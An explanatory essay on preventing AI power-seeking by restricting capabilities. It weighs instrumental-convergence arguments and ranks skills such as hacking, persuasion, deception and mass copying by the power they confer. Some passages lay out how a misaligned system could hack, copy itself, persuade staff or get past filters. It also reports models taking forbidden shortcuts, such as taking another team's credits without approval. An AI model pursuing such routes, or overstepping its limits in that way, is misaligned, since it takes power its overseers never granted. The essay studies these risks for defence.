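# Restricting AI capabilities to prevent power-seeking: which skills confer power, and what it costs to withhold them

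## What does it mean to prevent AI power-seeking by restricting capabilities?

Restricting capabilities is one of several proposed ways to keep an artificial intelligence system from taking power that nobody meant it to have. Most research on the problem tries to shape a system's goals, whereas a capability restriction limits what the system can do. For example, a system that lacks hacking skills cannot break into computers, whatever its goals are. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the underlying worry in a form that supporters and critics still use, and briefly argued for restricting capabilities.

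Power here means things such as money, computing resources, influence over people and physical force, which help a wide range of agents pursue a wide range of goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a mathematical treatment, defines it similarly, as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Power-seeking is when an AI system tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. This definition excludes many harms. Carlsmith imagines a system running an electrical grid that, in certain storms, supplies town A but leaves town B without electricity. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system is not trying to gain anything. It would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries to town A, or resisted engineers trying to take it off the grid.

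Power-seeking also differs from misuse, in which a person has the harmful aim and the system does what that person asks. A power-seeking system acts on its own initiative, and its users may be surprised by what it does. Because the same skill can serve both, people easily mistake a safeguard against misuse for a safeguard against power-seeking.

### Why power would help with most goals

The main reason to expect power-seeking is the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking and acquiring resources help with almost any other goal. Even a robot that only fetches coffee has a reason to stay on, because it cannot fetch coffee once someone has switched it off. Carlsmith explains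 that these instrumental goals give an agent more options, and an agent that prefers some outcomes to others does better, other things equal, when it can reach more outcomes.

Carlsmith's claim is empirical and conditional. It covers systems that plan, have some faulty objective, and understand the world well enough to see how power would serve that objective. He allows that designers might manage to train such a system never to consider plans that involve seizing power. But the system would then have to keep passing over a useful option that it can see, and he suspects this is hard to arrange.

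In one small demonstration, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide and seek, rewarding hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them. The players learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, though they got no direct reward for handling them. The setting was very simple, and nobody was trying to train this behavior out.

Carlsmith argues that most people don't seem especially power-hungry because power is hard for them to get. Few try to found a billion-dollar company, because the returns on the effort are too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power an agent seeks therefore depends on its abilities and situation as well as its goals, and restricting an AI's capabilities is an attempt to use that dependence to limit its power-seeking.

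### Useful is not the same as pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts that power would help agents with many different goals. He thinks this doesn't show that many agents will pursue power, let alone that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, as a prediction of catastrophe requires. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

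Thorstad also does not think that faulty goals are enough to make an AI system dangerous. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has the wrong goals but threatens nobody. The well-known failures tend to involve very simple systems, such as an agent that had to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see and put a bucket over its head. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sound moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question about its conduct is poor evidence of what it would do if it had the means.

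His other target is a family of mathematical results. In the best known of them, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They defined the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward at s, V* is the total discounted reward from the best course of action starting at s, and E averages over the possible assignments of rewards to states. Turner and colleagues then compared states by the futures reachable from each. If the futures reachable from one state include a copy of those reachable from another, the first state is better under at least as many reshufflings of the rewards as the second is. An agent that has shut down can't reach any other state, so shutting down is a poor move under most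 reshufflings.

Thorstad replies that nobody makes an agent by reshuffling values among states. In his example, an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. If the 3 is swapped with the 1 attached to some other state, the agent avoids shutdown. But the agent pursues the values it has, and if training gave it those values for good reasons, it did not avoid the others by luck, just as it is not luck that Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He adds that the result is easy to reverse. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent can count sheep for ever, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there and stay. In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he also objected that such models assume an agent wise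 enough to overpower humanity but not wise enough to grasp why it should not.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) offered a partial defence and set out to prove a more general result. It models an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events and maximises expected utility. Nobody knows the agent's goals, so Tarsney treats its utility function as random. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider set of probability distributions over the final outcomes. Under several precise definitions of "wider", an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one.

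So the thesis has some truth in it, but Tarsney also proves that no such measure can rank every pair of positions. In a case with four possible outcomes, one option might let the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with every outcome but one will choose the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome will choose the second, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. Without some knowledge of a random agent's goals, we can't predict which option it will choose.

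The uncertainty shrinks for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost for certain, because nearly every goal favours that position over nearly every other. In a crowded world, where even the strongest agent has no real chance of such power, Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict rather little. He does not claim that training gives real systems random goals, so Thorstad's main point still stands. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which studies a language model at successive stages of its training, takes the sensible view that such criticisms change what the evidence has to show but do not remove the worry. The argument seems to establish that a system has an incentive to seek power, and that this incentive grows with its chances of success, but it falls well short of showing that the system will do so.

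Evidence from recent systems is modest. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured what models tend to do (propensity) rather than what they can do (capability). The researchers gave ten language models seven office tasks on a simulated computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, the model had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took one. Telling the models that success was critical did not change the rate. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could finish the task, raised the number of runs with a shortcut from 4 in 210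 to 37 in 210.

Bending a rule to finish an assigned task falls far short of seizing power, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent planning against the users. The options available to the model affected the rate most, and designers have some control over those options.

### Three properties and three levers

Carlsmith worries about systems that combine three properties. Roughly, a system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some task that, when done that well, gives significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans in this sense. A thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that merely writes a business plan on request,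 since it is not using the plan to choose its own actions.

Strategic awareness is a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power. A system that has it could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks it because it models only a Go board. A planner without strategic awareness would not recognize power as a means to anything, and one without advanced capabilities might seek power and fail. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from systems with all these properties by 2070, and a year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

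To prevent power-seeking, a designer can work on an AI system's objectives, its capabilities or its circumstances. Most of the research is on objectives, which are hard to control. Designers usually train a system on a stand-in for what they want, and the system may satisfy the stand-in without doing what they want. For example, one program that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks. A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the measure of success is perfect. If a green arrow marks the exit of every training maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows rather than exits.

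Controlling a system's circumstances means controlling what it has the opportunity to do and what it stands to gain or lose by doing it. People often manage one another this way. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money. Carlsmith pays him for the work, keeps him away from the company bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft. This assumes that Bob is not much of a hacker. If he were, he might have access to the account without anyone knowing, so how much control circumstances provide depends on capabilities.

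### The case for a weaker system

The case for restricting capabilities begins with the difficulty of prediction: people cannot foresee how an advanced system will go wrong, because it finds solutions they would not have thought of. That ability is also part of what makes it useful. Weak systems surprise their designers too, as the boat did, but their faults are generally easy to fix. If overseers cannot understand a system's plans, they may not get the chance to fix its faults.

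Almost by definition, a less capable system has a harder time getting, keeping and using power. But a particular skill can matter more than the general level of capability. Carlsmith notes that even a system that is weak in other fields could spread widely if it were highly competent at hacking into computers and copying itself.

From this he infers that a weaker system has more reason to cooperate with people and settle for the power they give it. Suppose, for example, that a system values a successful grab for power at 1, a failed one at 0, and ordinary cooperation at 0.3. It does better to cooperate unless its chance of success is above 30%. Taking away a skill lowers that chance without changing the values. The main attraction of this approach is that it can still work after an attempt to control the system's objectives has failed, because nobody has to find out what the system wants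 or change it.

By the same arithmetic, a system that values cooperation at only 0.01 will attempt to gain power even with a one-in-fifty chance of success, and a system that misjudges its chances may try at any odds. This kind of cooperation is also provisional, because it depends on an attempt being likely to fail. Carlsmith observes that once Bob learns to hack into bank accounts, he is more likely to consider plans that involve doing so. A restriction therefore has to hold despite whatever the system learns after its release, which seems easier to ensure when its parameters stay fixed. It also has to hold despite the pressure on developers to scale up their systems, which Carlsmith expects to be strong.

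If Thorstad is right, restricting capabilities guards against something improbable, which justifies smaller sacrifices. The argument for restriction doesn't assume that most AI systems would try to seize power, only that some might and that nobody can reliably tell which.

### Removal, suppression and gating

A developer can withhold a skill such as hacking (finding flaws in software and using them to break into computers) by removing, suppressing or gating it. Removing the skill means preventing the model from learning to hack, perhaps by keeping the relevant material out of its training data, or deleting the skill afterwards. The model then cannot produce a working attack for anyone, including itself. If the skill is suppressed, the model could still produce the attack, but the developer has trained it to refuse or filters its output. If the skill is gated, the model uses it only for approved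 users or purposes. For example, a security firm that has proved its identity gets help testing its own network, and the model refuses everyone else.

Any of these methods can work against misuse. A thief who wants to break into a bank gets no help from a model that lacks the necessary knowledge, refuses the request, or is behind access controls he can't get past.

The danger can also come from the system itself. Suppose an AI system that runs a company's servers has picked up a faulty objective, and more computing power than the company allows would help it pursue that objective. If the developer has removed its hacking skill, it cannot hack its way to more. If training has only suppressed the skill, the system can still hack, and only a habit of refusing holds it back. That habit is mainly a response to requests from users, and in this case no user is asking. It also comes from the same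 training that the developer relied on to give the system good objectives, which has already failed in this scenario. Gating access to the skill protects even less, because it only checks who the customer is. Once a security firm passes that check, a misaligned model working there can use the skill.

Of these restrictions, only removal acts on the capabilities lever in Carlsmith's framework. Refusal training acts on something close to objectives, while filters and gates act on circumstances. Most restrictions in force in 2026 suppress or gate capabilities rather than remove them, so they can considerably reduce misuse while leaving a misaligned system about as able to seize power as before.

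Some restrictions on users also restrict the system. A filter that screens every command the system issues, including those no user asked for, restrains the system as long as the system cannot get around it. That condition is harder to rely on with hacking, because a model that is good at breaking into computers is the one most likely to find a way past the filter.

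## What makes a skill confer significant power?

Before a developer can delete the skills that would let a misaligned model gain power, someone has to decide which skills those are. The test is what the model could do for itself, whereas the test for suppression and gating, when they guard against misuse, is what a customer could do with the model's help. Hacking is an easy candidate for removal, because a system that can break into computers can take money and machines without anyone's permission, but most skills are harder to judge.

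This section starts from Carlsmith's standard for advanced capabilities, which is outperforming the best humans on tasks that "grant significant power in today's world". Nearly every term in that standard needs explaining.

### The parts of the definition

A skill does not confer significant power just because an AI system is better at it than any human. A pocket calculator outperforms every mathematician at long division without posing a threat. Even at a task that does confer power, outperforming the best human does not ensure success, because powerful people seldom work alone. Carlsmith points out that a system may be far better than the best individual and still lose to the best groups of people, who have the best available technology, including AI systems that behave as intended. For example, a system slightly better than the world's best hacker would face whole security departments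 at banks and governments.

The definition therefore depends mostly on what counts as "significant", and Carlsmith gives no threshold. He gives a figure only for a related idea, high-impact power-seeking, with more than $1 trillion of total damage across systems as an example. He wants to pick out systems whose power-seeking, in aggregate, would be worth taking seriously as a route to disempowering nearly everyone. This makes the definition slightly circular, because judging whether a skill counts already requires a view of how AI systems might take over.

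The definition also leaves open who gets the power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, even though having many people like him helped Britain acquire an empire. An AI system that does brilliant research for a drug company may likewise enrich only the company. A skill matters for power-seeking if the system could keep the proceeds or decide how to use them.

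Carlsmith wrote about "today's world" in 2021, and he admits that the power a skill brings can change dramatically as society and technology change. Hacking brings more power as people connect more factories, vehicles and weapons to computer networks, and less as they secure those networks. Any list of power-conferring skills will therefore go out of date, and a developer who removed the right ones in 2021 might need a different list now.

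Carlsmith counts many small systems as one if together they automate the task almost completely. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how this might happen. An agent asked for a financial report gets a second agent to search for news and company filings, a third to extract the figures, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trend. None of them could have produced the report alone. So taking a skill out of each model does not guarantee that a group of them lacks it. People may also fail to notice when a group becomes capable enough to worry about, because tests of individual models will not show it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that a network of agents routinely solves but no single member can.

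Carlsmith concedes that the standard is imprecise. He deliberately sets it low, so it includes some systems that might not be very threatening even in aggregate. He leans towards a condition that is necessary for danger rather than sufficient, and he doubts that any good threshold is both. The more precise threshold he favours is much stricter and requires machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he thinks the danger could arise before then. A developer who removed every skill that meets the low standard would also remove some harmless ones.

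### A different bar from AGI and superintelligence

Discussions of AI risk often use the terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, collects several definitions of AGI. The table lists three of them alongside Carlsmith's threshold and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

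| Threshold | How many tasks? | How well? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capabilities (Carlsmith) | Some set of tasks that give significant power | Better than the best humans |
| AGI, as OpenAI's charter frames it | Most economically valuable work | At or above human level |
| High-level machine intelligence, common in expert surveys | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, used in some forecasts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as well as the best professionals |
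| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Virtually all domains of interest | Far better than humans |

A system that broke into computers better than any human, but could not hold a conversation or plan a holiday, would pass Carlsmith's test and fail every other test in the table. A system that did every job about as well as a typical person would count as high-level machine intelligence, yet it might not outperform the best humans at anything. Carlsmith's threshold therefore requires less breadth than AGI but, compared with some definitions, more skill. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would pass it easily.

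AI models have uneven abilities, so a developer can learn very little from an overall ability score about whether a model has one dangerous skill. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 scheme that compares AI models with a well-educated adult on ten kinds of mental ability. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious gaps in abilities such as long-term memory. Sarma and colleagues think dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI, however one defines it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already tie their extra safeguards to particular capabilities rather than to general intelligence.

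### Four questions to ask of any skill

Carlsmith gives no procedure for deciding which skills qualify. But his discussion of how a system might win power, or fail to, suggests four questions:

1. What resource does the skill yield?
2. What else must the system already have?
3. How fast do humans notice and respond?
4. Does the advantage survive once others have the same skill?

**Yield.** *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats AI as a centre of power alongside states, companies and the public, distinguishes five forms of power: physical, economic, authoritative, epistemic (deciding what counts as fact) and narrative (shaping how people interpret the facts). Those who hold one form can often convert it into another. For example, someone with a lot of data can use it to make money in markets, influence policy or aim weapons. The importance of a skill's yield therefore depends on what the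 system can exchange it for. Money buys almost anything, so it confers far more power than a high score in a video game, which the system can exchange for almost nothing.

How much power a skill confers depends partly on what else is needed to use it. Even a brilliant weapons designer needs a laboratory, materials and staff, and Carlsmith mentions that a computer chip factory costs billions of dollars. Persuasion seems to need only an audience, and according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), how much power it gives depends on who that audience is. In a strongly hierarchical government or company, a system only has to persuade the leaders, who can direct everyone else. The system would also need people for physical work until robots are as common and dexterous as humans.

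Patel goes further and argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and much less from clever scheming. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate and that government gives him authority, not because he can outthink everyone. This seems right about how people gain power, and it suggests that an AI system would need more than skill. But some ways of gaining power don't require anyone's trust, such as breaking into a computer and copying itself there.

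A skill confers more power when its use is hard for people to stop or reverse. Carlsmith contrasts a system caught trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, which its laboratory can shut down, with one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, which would be much harder to get rid of. On AI that concentrates power in a few hands, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting the problem would fail. Skills that need large installations, such as manufacturing, give people more to notice and more time to react.

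How much power a skill confers depends partly on how capable rivals are. Bostrom had written of "superpowers" in fields such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation. An agent has a superpower only if its ability in the field substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler's report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, separates superpowers from "supercapabilities", which need only be enormous by present standards. If defenders have equally good systems, a supercapability at hacking may bring little power. Drexler adds that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of their security. These proofs don't cover every risk, though, and an employee can still give away a password.

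Drexler's argument depends on defenders preparing in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a country or company could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance by buying land and scarce minerals before others recognised their importance, or by using its influence to shape regulation. An AI system with a lead might do the same. A skill that everyone will soon have can therefore still confer power if the first holder keeps its gains after others catch up.

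### Hard cases

A chess program first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and today's programs are far better than any person. But winning at chess gives a system almost nothing it could use to gain power, so the other three questions hardly arise. Patel suspects games have misled people here, because Go and Diplomacy reward strategic reasoning in isolation from everything else that makes someone powerful.

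Protein-structure prediction, which means working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, does not confer significant power on its own. Its results can lead to medicines and perhaps to weapons, but a predicted shape is only an early step. The system would still need to design something, make it and test it, which takes laboratories and, for a drug, years of trials. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for the task, also gives nobody much of a lead, because anyone can download its predictions. The skill could still be one part of a group of systems that designs pathogens, and in that case a developer would have to assess the group.

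Stock trading is more of a borderline case. It yields money directly, without a laboratory, and nobody has much reason to stop a system that trades lawfully. How much the system can make depends on its starting capital. If it started with $100,000 and doubled its money every year, which would be an astonishing record, it would have about $102 million after ten years. That is a fortune for a person but far less than the price of one chip factory. If it started with $1 billion from a fund, the same growth would bring it to about $1 trillion, though its own orders would start moving prices against it long before then.

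Competition is the larger obstacle. Once other traders have equally good systems, prices soon reflect what they all know, and profits shrink. Trading skill therefore confers significant power only on a system with a large sum to invest, control over the proceeds and a long lead over its rivals. Such a system would still keep what it earned before they caught up.

Translation and accounting are hard cases too, because it is easy to confuse the skill with the position. A system that translates for two governments could distort their negotiations, and one that keeps a company's books could hide payments to itself. A mediocre translator or bookkeeper in the same position could try the same things. Greater skill mainly helps the system avoid detection, and bilingual officials and auditors can check its work. Translation also gives little advantage over others, because nearly everyone can use a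 machine for it. Removing either skill would sacrifice something useful, whereas a second, independent check on the work would address the danger that comes from the position.

### Can numbers make up for skill?

A skill that gives one person little power may confer much more when a developer can run a great many copies of a model that has it. This could be true even of a model that answered emails and filled in forms only as well as a typical clerk, and did not outperform the best humans at anything. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), argued that AI systems with merely human-like skills would threaten civilisation if they were about as numerous as people and set out to disempower them. He estimated that the computers used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

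More recent estimates are also large and very uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a rough calculation from October 2025, estimated about 7 million "digital workers" for a company like OpenAI, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The calculation covers only tasks that AI can already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could fill 7 million jobs. A year later, a report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* series estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, or billions using efficient open ones. For comparison, *Counting AGIs* likens 100 million systems, each as productive as a typical American worker, to doubling the US workforce.

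Copies may also work faster than people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei imagines millions of instances of a powerful model, each running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million instances at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people if they never had to wait, but Amodei acknowledges that the physical world and other software may slow them down.

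Running many copies of an AI confers power only if the copies act together. Millions of copies that each do what a different customer asked are not a single force. If they did have a common aim, they might cooperate more easily than people do. Tomašev and colleagues note that digital agents can exchange information very quickly, and that one coordinator could deal with every agent directly, without layers of managers. Copies of one model are also less likely to have conflicting goals, but that doesn't make them safer if the goal they share is faulty.

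However, a group's power probably grows more slowly than its size, because large groups of agents have their own problems. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists agents that understand a shared task in incompatible ways, groups that settle too early on a wrong answer, and errors that spread as agents reuse one another's work. Connecting the agents more densely speeds up coordination but also helps mistakes spread.

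The four questions have different answers for mass office work than for hacking. Office work brings in revenue and, in time, creates dependence, since an organisation that has dismissed its clerks cannot easily switch off the AIs that replaced them. Running enough copies of the AI takes an enormous amount of hardware, which normally belongs to somebody else. People might be slow to respond because the change could happen gradually, without any alarming event. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, with no single AI outthinking humanity. If rivals run equally good copies, the advantage goes to whoever can run the most. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore expects a nation's power to depend on how many AI chips it has as well as on how capable its AI systems are.

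Many copies of a system can therefore have significant power even when no single skill confers it, provided that the copies share an aim and control enough computing resources, and that people have come to rely on them. Carlsmith's definition fits this case awkwardly because the result depends on what "the best humans" means. If it means individuals, a million cooperating copies easily outperform them at running the administration of a large country, and the group counts as one advanced system. If it means whole organisations, the group may fail the test and still be dangerous, even though Carlsmith meant the test to err towards including too much.

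Removing skills would do little to prevent this kind of power, because customers are paying for the skills that confer it. A developer would instead have to limit how many copies run at once and what they can do without human approval.

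## Which skills meet that test, and how good at them are current systems?

Capping the number of copies doesn't help with a skill so powerful that one copy is enough. Developers who want to remove such skills need to know which ones they are, and several researchers have published lists. They have written much less about how a system would use those skills to gain power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points to a lack of step-by-step accounts of how present capabilities could lead to catastrophe. These steps matter because removing a skill achieves little if something at a later step would stop the system anyway.

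### What the published lists name

The oldest list is in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes six "superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading group's guide to the book, pairs each with its uses. For example, a system could use hacking to steal money and hardware, social manipulation to win support, and intelligence amplification to improve its own intelligence.

Carlsmith names five kinds of task: scientific research, engineering, strategy (business, military or political), hacking, and persuasion or manipulation. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) asks what minimum set of abilities a system would need to take over the world. He calls these crucial capabilities and discusses three, all of which could cause major damage, though he says there are no doubt others. According to the book chapter he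 was summarising, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed list. Researchers from several AI companies, universities and research institutes wrote the list to help developers decide what to test for. Each of its nine entries describes what a model would be able to do.

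| Skill | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Sotala | Shevlane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Hacking | Hacking | Cyberwarfare | Cyber-offence |
| Persuasion | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation; deception |
| Weapons-relevant science | Technology research | Scientific research | Biowarfare | Weapons acquisition |
| Engineering | Technology research | Engineering | – | – |
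| Strategy | Strategising | Business, military and political strategy | – | Political strategy; long-horizon planning |
| AI research | Intelligence amplification | Scientific research (not named separately) | – | AI development |
| Self-replication | – | – | – | Self-proliferation |
| Other | Economic productivity | – | "Something else" | Situational awareness |

All four lists include hacking, persuasion, and an entry that covers science useful for weapons. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists are not independent. Carlsmith drew on Bostrom's list of superpowers when he discussed how a system might gain power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines its category of dangerous capabilities with eight of the nine entries from Shevlane and colleagues, in much the same words.

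The lists also differ in purpose. Bostrom and Carlsmith list skills that would help a system gain power. Sotala looks for skills that could cause great damage, and he introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for a position strong enough to threaten a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. This is a much lower bar than Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which means the ability to dominate the world completely. Shevlane and colleagues cover misuse as well as misaligned systems, so their list includes skills that a developer might want to withhold only from customers. They leave out generally useful abilities such as reading text and browsing the internet, though these could also help a system do harm.

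Two of their entries do not fit the definition of a power-conferring skill. Situational awareness is a model's ability to recognize what it is and whether people are testing it, which helps it avoid oversight but does not directly give it resources. Long-horizon planning is closer to what Carlsmith calls agentic planning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also lists power-seeking itself as a dangerous capability, which blurs the distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do.

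Regulators and companies have adopted similar ideas. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that sign it follow a set procedure to identify systemic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares the Code with companies' own policies, signatories must consider a model's capabilities as one source of risk.

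The developers' policies set thresholds for particular skills. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. Developers promise to guard a model's parameters against theft and add safeguards to its release as it approaches a threshold. These measures control who can obtain or use the skill but don't remove it from the model.

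### Hacking

To gain power by hacking, a system first has to find a flaw in some software and write code that exploits it. Once inside a network, it must work out where to go next and avoid the people and programs that look for intruders. Shevlane and colleagues count all of this as part of the skill. The system must then take and keep something it can use, such as money, information, computing power or control of automated equipment.

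Keeping stolen resources is probably the step most likely to fail. Banks can sometimes freeze or reverse a payment, and owners can disconnect a computer when they discover an intruder. Computing power is especially useful to steal because it lets an AI system run more copies of itself or train new systems. But a large model needs a lot of specialised hardware, and the people who pay for that hardware have good reason to notice when someone else uses it.

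Testers can measure much of this route directly by seeing how far a model gets in a practice network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preview model Anthropic announced in April 2026 was the first to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had also said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and did not plan to release it generally.

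Ten attempts are a small sample, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The length of the attack makes the result more impressive. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96% chance of success on each step to finish three attempts in ten. At 90% per step it would finish about three in a hundred, and at 99% nearly three in four. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model may be able to retry one, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show how a small gain in reliability on each step could turn a model that almost never completes an attack into one that usually does.

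A simulation can't establish how well the same model would do against a bank whose security staff are watching and have something to lose. It also doesn't test the last step, because a practice network contains nothing worth keeping.

Riegler and colleagues raise another difficulty: hacking tests measure a model together with the software around it. They built a flaw-finding system around a very small language model. With handmade tools, the system found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without the tools, it found none that they could confirm by making the program crash, although it pointed to the right line of code for two. They also describe a much larger system, AgentFlow, which automatically improves the software around a model. Using a model with published parameters, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, all of which the browser's maker confirmed.

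Testing the model alone may therefore miss some of what it can do with good tools. Removing the skill may also accomplish less than a developer hopes, because a model that knows almost nothing about hacking can still operate a program that does most of the hacking, if somebody has built the program and given the model access.

Even so, hacking does well on the four questions from the previous section. It yields several kinds of resources, needs little more than a network connection to start, and may go unnoticed for a long time. The main doubt, raised by Drexler, is that defenders may have equally good systems.

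### Persuasion

Persuasion could give a system people to act for it, which is what it most obviously lacks. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and threats as ways a system could get human labour. It might also support a political candidate, lobby against a law that would restrict it, or spread enough confusion and mistrust that institutions respond badly. Shevlane and colleagues describe a persuasive model as one that can change people's beliefs, including by convincing them of falsehoods, and can get them to do things they otherwise would not, even unethical things.

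They treat deception as a separate skill from persuasion. A deceptive model has to construct a believable lie, predict how the listener will react and keep track of what it must not reveal. A system can often use the two skills together, but it can also use either alone. It can persuade an official to give it more authority with an honest argument, or hide a theft, which requires convincing people only that nothing has happened.

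For persuasion to confer power, the system must reach someone who controls something valuable, change that person's mind, and get them to act. Other people must then accept the result or fail to notice it. The step from changing someone's mind to getting them to take a risky action seems the most likely to fail. A person persuaded that AI systems deserve more freedom may still refuse to hand over a password. Organisations also arrange things so that persuading one person is not enough. If a payment needs three people's approval and the system has an independent, even chance of persuading each of them, it will succeed one time in eight. Otherwise, at least one person will refuse and may report the request.

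A system that talks to millions of people can sometimes get what it needs by persuading any one of them. If it needs one employee at any of a thousand companies to run a program, a success rate of one in a thousand may be enough. Talking to many people helps much less when the system has to persuade a specific person, such as a particular head of government or the only engineer who can remove its restrictions.

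These differences affect what a developer can learn from a test of persuasion. Asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation measures the second step of the route. Asking them to give up money or time measures something closer to the third, and is more informative about power. A good score on either test would not show that a model could get a large favour from someone who knows it may be trying to manipulate them, who can ask a colleague, and whose job is to refuse such requests. A test of single conversations also would not measure the influence a system could build up over months as somebody's trusted assistant.

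One expert comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists automated persuasion among the things that would make extreme outcomes more likely if companies and governments carried on as usual. The comment is a forecast, and it concerns people misusing AI at least as much as AI systems seeking power for themselves.

Persuasion seems hard to suppress or gate in practice, because a model cannot easily distinguish a customer's advertising copy from manipulation. It may be even harder to remove, because it depends on the same understanding of people that makes a model a good teacher or salesman.

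### Weapons-relevant science

Weapons give power less directly than money or computers do. A person who misuses an AI system to make a weapon may want only to kill, but a system that seeks power needs the weapon to gain it something else, perhaps because people give in to its threats or can no longer oppose it. Carlsmith thinks such threats could play a key part in a system's pursuit of other ends. He also notes that a system may be harder to deter than a country because it has no fixed territory to strike back at.

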